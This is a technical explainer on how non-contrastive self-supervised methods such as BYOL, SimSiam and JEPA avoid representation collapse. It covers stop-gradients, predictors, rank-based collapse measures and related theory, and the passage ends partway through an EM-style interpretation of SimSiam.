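# How self-supervised learning without negative pairs avoids collapse: stop-gradient, prediction heads and redundancy reduction

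## Learning from pairs of views, and why a constant output minimises the loss

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The researcher builds a task from the data, and the network learns useful features by solving it. A very common task for images relies on the fact that a photograph still shows the same thing after cropping or colour changes. The network receives two altered copies of one photograph, and training adjusts the network's weights until both copies give nearly the same output. The trained network then serves as a starting point for other tasks where labels are scarce, such as classifying images or detecting objects.

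A network can match any two copies of a photograph perfectly without learning anything, by ignoring its input and giving the same output for every photograph. The usual fix was to also train the network to give different photographs different outputs. Since 2020, several methods have learned good features without this extra training signal, and the reason they work is still partly disputed.

### One photograph, from views to probe

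A *view* is an altered copy of a photograph. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes views by cutting out a random patch, resizing it to full size, distorting its colours and blurring it. If the photograph shows a dog on a beach, one view might show the dog's head with a green tint, and another a blurry haunch and some sand. These two views form a *positive pair*. A view of this photograph and a view of a different one form a *negative pair*.

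The choice of alterations matters a lot. Cropping alone worked badly for Chen and colleagues. They suspect that patches of one photograph mostly share the same mix of colours, so a network can match them by colour without recognising the dog. Colour distortion removes that shortcut. Other kinds of data need other views. In speech, a view is a segment of a recording with added noise or reverberation, and the method assumes that one person speaks throughout (Lepage and Dehak, 2026, *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*). *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for masked inputs, later frames of a video, or the same scene from another angle.

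Each view $v$ passes through two networks in a row. The first, the *encoder* $f$, turns the image into a vector of numbers, its features. In the 2020 papers it was typically a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 24 million weights that outputs 2,048 features. The second, the *projector* $g$, is a small network of two or three layers that maps the features to another vector, the *embedding* $z = g(f(v))$, which has 128 numbers in SimCLR. The loss is computed only from the embeddings. After training, researchers discard the projector and keep the encoder.

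Chen and colleagues found the features more than 10% better than the embedding for classification. They attribute this to the loss, which removes from the embedding whatever differs between views, including information a later task may need. To test this, they added rotation to the alterations and trained small classifiers to identify which of four angles had been used. Accuracy was 67.6% from the features and 25.6% from the embedding, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

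The standard test of features is the *linear probe*. The researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a single linear layer to predict the class from the features. The images usually come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A linear layer can do little by itself, so its accuracy mostly reflects how well the encoder has separated the classes. If the features are constant, accuracy is 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

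### The constant solution

Call the two views of a photograph $v_1$ and $v_2$ and their embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$. The part of the loss that pulls a positive pair together is the *invariance term*. In its simplest form it is the squared distance between the embeddings, averaged over photographs and random alterations, and a squared distance cannot be negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

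Now let the network output one fixed vector $c$ for every view of every photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - c \rVert^2 = 0$$

No setting of the weights can give a lower loss than a constant output. This also holds for the many methods that scale the embeddings to length one and then minimise the negative cosine similarity, because a constant vector reaches that loss's minimum of −1.

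A network can easily produce a constant output, for example with zero weights and a non-zero bias in the projector's last layer. This constant solution also usually has a lower loss than a useful network. If one view shows a dog's head and the other a patch of sand, even an excellent encoder cannot always tell that they come from the same image, so it gives them somewhat different embeddings and its loss stays above zero. Researchers call the constant solution *complete collapse*, to distinguish it from *dimensional collapse*, where embeddings still vary but only along a few directions.

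One way to avoid collapse is to train the network to reconstruct the hidden part of an image pixel by pixel, because a constant embedding is useless for that task. However, networks trained on pixels tend to do worse on a linear probe than networks trained on pairs of views, according to *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). That is a good reason to keep the invariance term and prevent collapse another way.

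### Pushing other photographs away

SimCLR's protection is a contrastive loss, meaning a loss with negative pairs. A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views. For a positive pair $(i, j)$ the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The numerator grows as the two views of the dog come together. The sum in the denominator runs over every other view in the batch, so the loss also falls as the dog moves away from everything else.

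A constant output no longer minimises the loss. If all embeddings are equal, every term in the fraction is equal and the loss is $\log(2N-1)$, about 9.7 for a batch of 8,192 photographs. If instead positive pairs match exactly and negative pairs have similarity zero, the loss for the same batch is about 0.56 with $\tau = 0.1$.

The drawback is that the sum needs many terms. Chen and colleagues trained with batches of 256 to 8,192 photographs, and the largest batch supplies 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. They needed 32 to 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, plus a special optimiser, because ordinary gradient descent can become unstable at such batch sizes. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) explain that so many negatives are necessary because most photographs are easy to tell apart from the dog, and only a large sample will contain a few that are hard.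 When they shrank the batch, the accuracy of their own SimCLR reproduction dropped quickly. Some methods use smaller batches by storing embeddings from earlier ones, but they then have to maintain that memory.

The formula also has a slight flaw, because when an image shows a dog, a photograph of a different dog counts as a negative and the loss pushes it away like any other. Lepage and Dehak note that researchers generally treat this effect as negligible.

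### A training loop without negative pairs

Grill and colleagues wanted to know whether negatives were necessary. They first trained a network to predict the outputs of another network whose weights were random and frozen. The random network scored 1.4% on the ImageNet probe, and the network trained to predict its outputs scored 18.8%. That is still poor, but the improvement suggested repeating the process with the better network as the new target. They built BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) on this idea.

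BYOL and several related methods share one training loop. Below, `online` is the encoder and projector trained by gradient descent, and `target` is a network of the same shape whose outputs serve as the training targets.

```
for each batch of images x:
    v1, v2 = alter(x), alter(x)             # two views of every image
    p1 = predictor(online(v1))              # (A) predictor
    p2 = predictor(online(v2))
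    t1 = stop_gradient(target(v1))          # (B) stop-gradient
    t2 = stop_gradient(target(v2))
    loss = distance(p1, t2) + distance(p2, t1)
    take a gradient step on loss for online and predictor
    target = m * target + (1 - m) * online  # (C) moving-average teacher
```

The *predictor* (A) is a small extra network on the online branch only. It predicts the target's embedding of one view from the online network's embedding of the other. The *stop-gradient* (B) makes the gradient computation treat the target's output as a fixed list of numbers, so the gradient only moves the online network towards the target, not the reverse. The *moving-average teacher* (C) is optional. With $m$ close to 1, the target's weights slowly follow the online network's. With $m = 0$, the target is a copy of the online network, so there is no separate teacher. The distance is $2 - 2\cos(p, t)$, the squared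 distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length one.

BYOL uses all three parts. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, proposed SimSiam, which they call "BYOL without the momentum encoder": it keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient and sets $m = 0$. (Grill and colleagues had seen their own method fail at $m = 0$, so this was a surprise.)

| Setting | BYOL | SimSiam |
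|---|---|---|
| Predictor | hidden layer of 4,096, output of 256 | hidden layer of 512, output of 2,048 |
| Stop-gradient | yes | yes |
| Moving average $m$ | 0.996, rising to 1 during training | 0 |
| Batch size in Chen and He's comparison | 4,096 | 256 |
| Linear probe after 100 epochs, same comparison | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Linear probe after 800 epochs, same comparison | 74.3% | 71.3% |

SimSiam does better than BYOL when both train for few epochs (passes through the training images), but BYOL gains more from long training, so the teacher seems to help even if training can work without it.

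BYOL's original result was also 74.3%, with a ResNet-50, against 69.3% for SimCLR with the same encoder and 76.5% for a ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues trained on the labels. BYOL's figure was 1.3 points above the best earlier self-supervised result that Grill and colleagues list for this encoder. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that a frozen self-supervised network reaches 88.4% on the same 1,000 classes. Their network has 7 billion weights, nearly 300 times as many as a ResNet-50, and learned from far more images, so the gap reflects differences in scale at least as much as differences in method.

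The loop does not remove the constant solution. Suppose the online and target networks both output $c$ for every image, and the predictor maps $c$ to $c$. The loss is then at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the moving average leaves the output unchanged. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria exist but report that training never ended up in one. They argue that it need not, because the loop does not follow the gradient of any single loss. The online network is updated to lower the loss, but the target's weights move towards the online network's weights whether or not that lowers the loss.

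### Predicting one part of an image from another

The loop also covers most examples of a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, a model that predicts the embedding of one part or view of an input from another. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, write the BYOL and SimSiam loss and the JEPA loss in the same form, with only the inputs changed:

$$\lVert\, \text{predictor}(\text{online}(v_1)) - \text{stopgrad}(\text{target}(v_2)) \,\rVert^2$$

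In I-JEPA, the image version from 2023, $v_1$ is one large block of the photograph with some pieces missing, and the predictor must predict the target network's output for four smaller blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image. The main difference from BYOL is that the predictor also receives the position of each missing patch. A BYOL embedding has to agree across views, so information about a patch's position is a nuisance, whereas an I-JEPA embedding of the dog's head can differ from the embedding of its tail as long as one is predictable from the other. The target network is a moving average, as in BYOL.

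The term JEPA is used loosely. Balestriero and LeCun use it for any method that predicts one view's embedding from another's while keeping the embeddings from degenerating, and their definition makes the predictor optional.

### Two ways of keeping the constant out

Methods without negative pairs fall into two families. *Asymmetric* methods treat the two branches differently, through a predictor, a stop-gradient, a teacher or some mixture of these, and have no term against collapse in the loss. BYOL, SimSiam and I-JEPA belong here, and so does DINO, the ancestor of DINOv3, which does without a predictor. *Regularised* methods keep the invariance term and add an explicit penalty $R$ on the batch of embeddings $Z$:

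$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda\, R(Z)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $R$ is large when the embeddings bunch together or repeat the same information in several dimensions. Barlow Twins, VICReg and LeJEPA differ mainly in their choice of $R$. Recent work such as *ViTAMINS* (2026) draws much the same distinction between methods that use a stop-gradient and methods that add a penalty, but a method can use both. For example, *MA-JEPA* (2026), a model for teams of agents that learn by trial and error, combines a moving-average target behind a stop-gradient with LeJEPA's penalty.

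In a regularised method, the constant output is no longer a minimum, provided $R$ is well chosen and $\lambda$ is large enough. The concern is partial failure. Balestriero and LeCun argue that many existing safeguards can be fully minimised while the embeddings remain degenerate, though they were proposing a replacement and so had reason to stress this. In an asymmetric method, the constant output still minimises the loss perfectly, so something about how training proceeds must keep the network away from it. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, gives the common answer for BYOL and SimSiam, that the predictor is the key to avoiding collapse as long as no gradient flows through the target. But DINO has no predictor, and *Drive vs. Decay* still listed the matter as an active research topic in October 2026. For both families, the question is what rules out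 the constant solution and under what conditions it stops doing so.

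## Kinds of collapse and how they are measured

In the most extreme form of collapse, the network gives every image the same embedding. Training can also produce embeddings that differ between images but are still poor, and the checks researchers use for constant output do not detect some of these partial failures.

### What can go wrong with the embeddings

The embeddings of $N$ images, each a vector of $d$ numbers, form the rows of a matrix $Z$. The covariance matrix of the embeddings describes how they spread around their average, and each of its $d$ eigenvalues is the variance along the corresponding eigenvector.

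In complete collapse all rows are equal, so every eigenvalue is zero. In dimensional collapse the rows differ, but only $r$ of the eigenvalues exceed a small threshold $\epsilon$, with $r$ smaller than both $N$ and $d$. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold because the variance of a real network never reaches exactly zero. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) separated the two kinds and linked dimensional collapse to strong correlations between dimensions. For example, if the fifth number of an embedding is always twice the third, the fifth adds no information.

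Dimensional collapse can occur even with negative pairs, which might be expected to spread embeddings through all the available space by pushing them apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR for 100 epochs and computed the covariance of its 128-dimensional embeddings on ImageNet's validation images. Some of the 128 directions had practically no variance.

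They traced this to two causes, using linear networks. In the first model the network is a single matrix, $z = Wx$, and an alteration adds noise to the input. Under the contrastive loss the weights then change as

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{alt}})$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ measures how much different images differ and $\Sigma_{\text{alt}}$ how much two views of one image differ, both weighted by the loss. Suppose the alterations change an image's tint more than tint varies between photographs. The bracket is then negative in that direction, and the weights that encode tint shrink towards zero.

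The second cause requires at least two layers but not strong alterations. The layers' singular values, which measure how strongly each layer passes on a given direction, grow at a rate proportional to their own size, so the largest grow fastest and the smallest barely grow. Both derivations leave out the nonlinear parts of real networks, and Jing and colleagues say the condition on strong alterations would take a different form in nonlinear networks.

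Embeddings can also collapse onto groups. Some methods, such as DINO, compare each embedding with a set of learned reference vectors called *prototypes* and train the network to match both views of an image to the same ones. Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, use the term *cluster collapse* for cases where the images use only some of the prototypes. The prototypes may also coincide, which *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (2024) named *partial prototype collapse*. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, count two prototypes as one if the angle between them is below about 13 degrees. By that count, DINO has 908 distinct prototypes out of 60,000.

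Sansone and colleagues also describe *intracluster collapse*, in which all images in a group get the same embedding, so a poodle and a labrador in the same group can't be told apart. This can happen without any dimensional collapse. For example, a thousand tight groups lying in a thousand perpendicular directions fill the space well, but each embedding contains only the information about which group its image belongs to.

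In the last kind of failure, the embeddings vary along many directions, but the variation is almost unrelated to the content of the input. The brain-recording networks described at the end of this section are an example.

### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of each of the embedding's $d$ numbers, or channels, across images. Chen and He first scale every embedding to length one. If the channels are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, an embedding has length close to $\sqrt{d}$, so after scaling each channel has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For SimSiam's 2,048 channels that is 0.022. The standard deviation stays near this value when SimSiam trains successfully and falls to zero when it collapses.

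This check catches complete collapse but can miss dimensional collapse. Suppose half of all images get the embedding $(1/\sqrt{d}, \dots, 1/\sqrt{d})$ and the other half get its negative. Every channel then has a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$, although the embeddings lie on a single line and take only two values. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) raised this objection to Chen and He's measure in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, since the standard deviation of each channel doesn't show whether the channels vary together.

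A better measure takes all channels together, through the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of $Z$. The textbook (algebraic) rank counts those that are not zero, which is of little use here because rounding errors alone make them non-zero. *Effective rank* instead treats the singular values as shares of a total and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

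The effective rank is 1 if all embeddings lie along a single direction, and it equals the number of directions if all are equally strong. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed using this quantity, with a tiny constant added to each $p_k$ for numerical stability, to judge networks without labels. The paper estimates it from 25,600 images.

The *participation ratio* works on the covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, which for centred embeddings are the squared singular values up to a constant factor:

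$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Suppose centred embeddings with four dimensions have singular values 3, 1, 0 and 0. The nonzero values make up 0.75 and 0.25 of the total. The entropy of these shares is 0.562, so the effective rank is $e^{0.562}$, or about 1.75. The nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are proportional to 9 and 1, so the participation ratio is $10^2/82$, or about 1.22.

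| Measure | Singular values 3, 1, 0, 0 | Singular values 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 2 | 4 |
| Effective rank from singular values (RankMe) | 1.75 | 4 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.38 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 4 |

Squaring gives the strongest direction more weight, so the measures based on eigenvalues come out lower. Papers use different versions. *Drive vs. Decay* computes effective rank from singular values, while *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (2026) computes it from eigenvalues. *SEEC* (2026), a study of photographs of the eye, uses the name effective rank for the participation ratio divided by $d$. Values from different papers therefore often can't be compared.

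The gap between algebraic and effective rank can be large. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) changed the training targets of a JEPA for graphs so that their algebraic rank could reach 128 instead of 2, but the targets' effective rank stayed between 1.6 and 2.0.

All the rank measures ignore the overall size of the embeddings, which matters when the output is nearly constant. RankMe's formula uses the embedding matrix without subtracting the average, so a nearly constant output has an effective rank close to 1, as it should. *IConE* (2026) subtracts the average embedding first, which leaves only tiny deviations. If these are rounding noise spread evenly over all directions, the effective rank can be high even though the output has collapsed. Reporting the standard deviation as well is safer.

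### Reading the loss

A network can score at chance on a linear probe without having collapsed. Chen and He note that a network whose loss diverges can also end up at 0.1% on ImageNet. The loss distinguishes the two cases. When they removed the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and the standard deviation of the normalized outputs fell to zero, which is collapse. When they instead froze the predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5% but the loss stayed high, so the network had failed to train rather than collapsed.

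A loss at its minimum is a warning sign, because a useful encoder's loss stays above the minimum. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) shows that choosing between runs by their loss can be misleading. Two deliberately weakened versions of its method, one of them without stop-gradient, finished at a cosine loss of −1.000, the lowest possible value. The full method finished at −0.926 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and −0.958 on small photographs (CIFAR-10), but its probe accuracy on the digits was 27 to 37 points higher than that of the weakened versions.

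Effective rank detected the collapse in the run without stop-gradient. It was 4.0 on the digits and 2.1 on the photographs, compared with 17.1 and 21.0 for the full method. The probe did not detect the collapse on the photographs, where both networks scored about 33%. But this was a weak test, because a linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 32.1%, so the full method had learned little there that a probe could detect.

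A network can also lower its loss by discarding only some distinctions. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that text encourages this more than images do. Many different words can plausibly fill a gap in a sentence, and a network that must predict the gap's embedding as a single point can lower its loss by giving those words similar embeddings, which blurs differences in meaning.

### Why a high rank is necessary but not sufficient

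A linear probe multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant, so the rank of its output is at most one more than the rank of the features. If the features have rank 2 and the task has 1,000 equally common classes, the output has rank at most 3, while the matrix of correct answers has rank 1,000. Garrido and colleagues use a standard theorem on approximating matrices to bound the probe's error. In this example, its squared error must be at least 99.7% of the squared error from guessing all zeros.

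For classification the argument is looser, because the probe only has to give the right class the highest score. A linear classifier can separate 1,000 classes spaced evenly around a circle, even though the points have only rank 2. Garrido and colleagues rely here on Cover's theorem, under which randomly labelled points are more likely to be linearly separable when their rank is higher. So high rank is usually, but not strictly, necessary for good classification, and the evidence for this is experimental.

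That evidence is fairly good within a single method. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 networks trained with five methods and found that the probe accuracy of the features generally rose with the rank of the embeddings, most clearly for DINO. Choosing training settings by the highest rank instead of by labelled accuracy lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average. The benefit should level off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that it levelled off slightly earlier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Raising the rank from 790 to 960 increased accuracy from 69.8% to 71.4%, with little gain above about 900.

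But high rank does not guarantee good features. Garrido and colleagues found that some of their full-rank networks were degenerate, and they advise against comparing ranks across methods. *IdEst* (2026) compared many large pretrained networks and found a rank correlation of only 0.49 between RankMe and accuracy. Accuracy had a stronger correlation, −0.74, with *intrinsic dimension*, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the embeddings lie. For example, a curve that winds through many dimensions has a high effective rank but an intrinsic dimension of one. The better networks tended to combine high rank with low intrinsic dimension.

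Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, explain why rank by itself can't certify quality. A network with random weights can have a high effective rank, and multiplying the embeddings by a suitable matrix can change their spectrum at will. In I-JEPA, rank rose early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. Their alternative is to count only variation that separates images:

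$$\Sigma_{\text{LiDAR}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

The LiDAR score is the effective rank of the matrix $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\Sigma_b\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the images' average embeddings and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of single views' embeddings around their own image's average. A direction adds little to the score if views of one image differ along it as much as different images do.

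When Thilak and colleagues varied I-JEPA's settings one at a time, the network with the highest RankMe had a probe accuracy of 56.8%, the one with the highest LiDAR had 67.9%, and the best had 70.6%. Part of LiDAR's advantage came from measuring on altered images, since choosing by RankMe computed on such images also gave the 67.9% network. When they varied all settings at random, the two measures ranked the networks about equally well.

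Li and colleagues predicted the probe accuracy of 22 SimSiam networks from the loss and a single number summarising each network's singular values, similar in purpose to effective rank. This number alone explained 21% of the differences in accuracy and the loss alone explained 6%, but together they explained 95%. Combining them probably helps because a low loss can come from good features or from collapse, and the singular values help distinguish the two. The fit covers only one method and two small encoders.

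### A collapse that passes the checks

Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues (2026), in *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?*, found a failure that these measures largely miss. They trained JEPAs on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, using a moving-average teacher and no loss term against collapse. Each recording was 30 seconds long, came from 32 electrodes and was cut into one-second patches, some of which were masked.

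Nearby electrodes pick up much the same signal at the same moment, so a network can usually infer a hidden patch from its neighbours. In some runs, however, the mask hid all electrodes at once for a stretch of time, leaving only earlier and later moments, which carry little information about the hidden ones. In those runs the network learned an easier solution, which was to output nearly the same vector for a given electrode and time whatever the brain was doing. As in I-JEPA, the predictor receives each patch's position, so it can reproduce that vector, and the loss falls towards zero.

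To show this, Guetschel and colleagues split each embedding into two parts:

$$z(n,c,t) = \mu(c,t) + \delta(n,c,t)$$

Here $\mu(c,t)$ is the average over all recordings $n$ for electrode $c$ and time $t$, and $\delta$ is the part that depends on the recording. During training, the fixed part $\mu$ grew by a factor of two to three, while $\delta$ shrank by a factor of five to ten. The paper calls this *bias-inflation collapse*. From about the third epoch, further training made the features perform worse on labelled tasks.

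Their training code had three alarms, none of which went off: an embedding standard deviation below 0.01 for 200 steps in a row, a loss above 10,000, and a loss below 0.001 within the first 500 steps. The standard deviation stayed high because the fixed vectors differ from one position to another. The loss fell, but too gradually to trigger the third alarm. The effective rank of the fixed vectors rose during training, from about 5 to about 25 on one dataset, so a researcher watching RankMe could have mistaken the collapse for progress. At the fourth epoch, the effective rank on the training recordings was about 26 in the collapsed run and 30 in a healthy one, a difference unlikely to raise suspicion. Guetschel and colleagues expect VICReg's penalties to miss the problem too, but they did not train a network with those penalties.

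Networks trained to reconstruct the raw signal did worse with these masks but did not collapse, because a fixed output per position can't match a signal that changes between recordings. The collapsed embeddings still reflected the strength of fast brain rhythms, in some datasets as well as non-collapsed embeddings did, but retained almost no information about slow ones.

One measure did reveal the collapse, which is the average size of $\delta$ divided by the spread of embeddings across electrodes within a recording. This ratio was between 0.36 and 0.56 with smaller masks, but with masks covering all electrodes it fell to 0.024 on one dataset and 0.047 on another. Across ten networks, its logarithm correlated with accuracy at 0.95 and 0.91 on the two datasets. But the ratio can only be calculated when every recording uses the same electrodes, and the training data mixed many layouts. Guetschel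 and colleagues found no reliable substitute for use during training, so they recommend avoiding masks that cover every electrode and testing the features on a labelled task.

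## The stop-gradient

BYOL, SimSiam and I-JEPA all use a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant during backpropagation. This changes the weight updates but not the value of the loss.

### What the operation changes

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight $w = 3$, and two views of an input are the numbers 1 and 2. The outputs are 3 and 6, and their squared distance is 9 with or without the stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the derivative of this loss with respect to $w$ is +6, so gradient descent lowers $w$, which shrinks both outputs and brings them closer together. With a stop-gradient on the second output, the derivative is −6, so gradient descent raises $w$, which moves the first output towards 6.

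SimSiam uses each view once for the prediction and once as the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 D(p_1, \text{stopgrad}(z_2)) + \tfrac12 D(p_2, \text{stopgrad}(z_1))$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the embeddings, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictor's outputs, and $D$ is the negative cosine similarity. The encoder receives a gradient from both views, but only through the predictor.

Let $F(\theta, \xi)$ be the loss when weights $\theta$ produce the predictions and weights $\xi$ produce the targets. SimSiam uses the same weights for both, so the true gradient of its loss has two parts:

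$$\frac{d}{d\theta} F(\theta, \theta) = \partial_1 F(\theta, \theta) + \partial_2 F(\theta, \theta)$$

The stop-gradient keeps the part that moves predictions towards targets ($\partial_1 F$) and drops the part that moves targets towards predictions ($\partial_2 F$).

Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL's updates are not the gradient of any loss, and Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved this for squared distances in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. Their proof shows that the updates fail a standard test. If two weights both descend the same smooth loss, differentiating the first weight's gradient by the second weight gives the same result as differentiating the second's by the first.

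A tiny example fails this test. Let the encoder be one weight $w$ and the predictor one weight $p$, so that the prediction is $pwx_1$ and the target is $wx_2$. The inputs have variance 1, and each view adds independent noise of variance $s$. The average gradients of half the squared error, with the stop-gradient, are

$$g_w = wp\,(p(1+s) - 1), \qquad g_p = w^2\,(p(1+s) - 1)$$

Differentiating $g_w$ by $p$ gives $w(2p(1+s) - 1)$, and differentiating $g_p$ by $w$ gives $w(2p(1+s) - 2)$. These differ by $w$, so they are equal only when $w = 0$, where the network has collapsed. The general theorem covers smooth networks with a linear last layer, for all but exceptional data.

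Ponce and colleagues also trained a real network, V-JEPA (the video version of I-JEPA), for 300,000 steps with a stop-gradient and no moving average. The original loss reached its lowest value early, and the weights never settled. Accuracy at recognising actions rose and then fell late in training.

### Removing it

Chen and He trained SimSiam with and without the stop-gradient and kept everything else the same, including the ResNet-50, the 100 epochs on ImageNet and the batch size of 512. With the stop-gradient, the linear probe reached 67.7% accuracy, averaged over five runs. Without it, the loss fell to its minimum of −1 and the probe scored 0.1%. Both versions had the predictor, batch normalisation and scaling to length one, so those parts don't prevent collapse by themselves.

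Removing the stop-gradient also makes an already trained network collapse. In *Posterior Sampling on Simsiam*, De Mello, Zhang and Ribeiro (2023) trained a SimSiam network on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs, then switched off the stop-gradient and continued training. They measured accuracy by giving each test image the most common class among its nearest labelled neighbours. Accuracy fell in the first epoch from 80% to 40%, about the level of an untrained network. After about 4,000 updates it had fallen to 10%, which is chance for the dataset's ten classes.

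For linear networks there is a proof that the plain loss leads to collapse. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, gave one under some assumptions about the data, and Ponce and colleagues removed those assumptions. If the encoder is a matrix $A$ and the predictor a matrix $B$, gradient descent on half the squared distance, without a stop-gradient, gives

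$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12 \lVert A \rVert^2 = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert BAx_1 - Ax_2 \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The right side is never positive, so the encoder shrinks to zero. The reason is simple: halving $A$ halves every error, whatever the predictor does. SimSiam scales its outputs to length one, so shrinking the weights does not lower its loss, and the proof does not directly cover it. Its collapse happens when the embeddings of all images turn to point the same way.

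### Stop-gradient without a predictor

The stop-gradient does nothing useful by itself. Chen and He removed the predictor, kept the stop-gradient, and again got 0.1%. The loss in that case is

$$\tfrac12 D(z_1, \text{stopgrad}(z_2)) + \tfrac12 D(z_2, \text{stopgrad}(z_1))$$

The first term contributes half of the gradient that flows through $z_1$ in the plain loss $D(z_1, z_2)$. The second term contributes half of the gradient that flows through $z_2$, because $D$ gives the same value when its two arguments swap places. Together they make

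$$\tfrac12 \nabla D(z_1, z_2)$$

This is the plain gradient at half its size. Training takes smaller steps in the same direction and collapses just the same.

The derivation relies on both terms of the loss, but Chen and He found that the one-sided loss, which keeps only the first term, also fails without a predictor. This is expected because both views come from the same random alteration process, so the two terms have the same gradient on average.

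The one-weight encoder shows the shrinking directly. The views are $x_1 = x + n_1$ and $x_2 = x + n_2$, where $x$ has variance 1 and the noises are independent with variance $s$. With a stop-gradient on $wx_2$ and no predictor, the average gradient of half the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(wx_1 - wx_2)\,x_1] = w\,\big((1+s) - 1\big) = sw$$

so that

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -sw, \qquad w(t) = w(0)\,e^{-st}$$

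The weight decays to zero despite the stop-gradient. The plain loss gives $2sw$, which is twice as fast, as the halving argument predicts.

The weight shrinks because the input is noisy. The network can't separate the noise in $x_1$ from the signal, so the best weight for predicting $wx_2$ from $x_1$ is $w/(1+s)$ instead of $w$. The next targets are computed with this smaller weight, so the best weight shrinks again. If $s = 0.1$ and the network reaches the best weight each time before the targets are refreshed, less than 1% of the original weight is left after 50 rounds.

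Tian and colleagues derived the equations for a full weight matrix $W$. Without a predictor or weight decay, they reduce to $dW/dt = -W\,\Sigma_{\text{alt}}$. This resembles the earlier equation for the contrastive loss but lacks the term $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ for the differences between images, so $W$ shrinks in every direction in which the alterations change the image. Adding a predictor changes the equation, because the gradient then passes through the predictor on one side only.

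### The alternation hypothesis

Chen and He suggested that SimSiam solves a different problem from the one its loss seems to define. They compared it to expectation–maximisation (EM), a family of statistical algorithms that estimate two sets of unknowns in turn.

1. Besides the network's weights $\theta$, there is a second set of variables: a vector $\eta_x$ for every image $x$, which stands for that image's representation. The loss is
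$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \eta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathcal{F}_\theta(T(x)) - \eta_x \rVert^2$$
where $\mathcal{F}_\theta$ is the encoder with its projector and $T$ is a random alteration.
2. An algorithm can minimise this by alternating. With the vectors fixed, it improves the weights by gradient descent. The vectors are constants at that stage, which is why a stop-gradient appears. With the weights fixed, the best $\eta_x$ is the network's average output over all alterations of $x$.
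3. SimSiam shortens both halves. It replaces the average with the output for one random view, and it takes a single gradient step before it refreshes the vectors.
4. One view is a crude substitute for the average, and the predictor makes up for this. The best guess at the embedding of an unseen view is the average embedding, so a trained predictor should learn to output something close to it.

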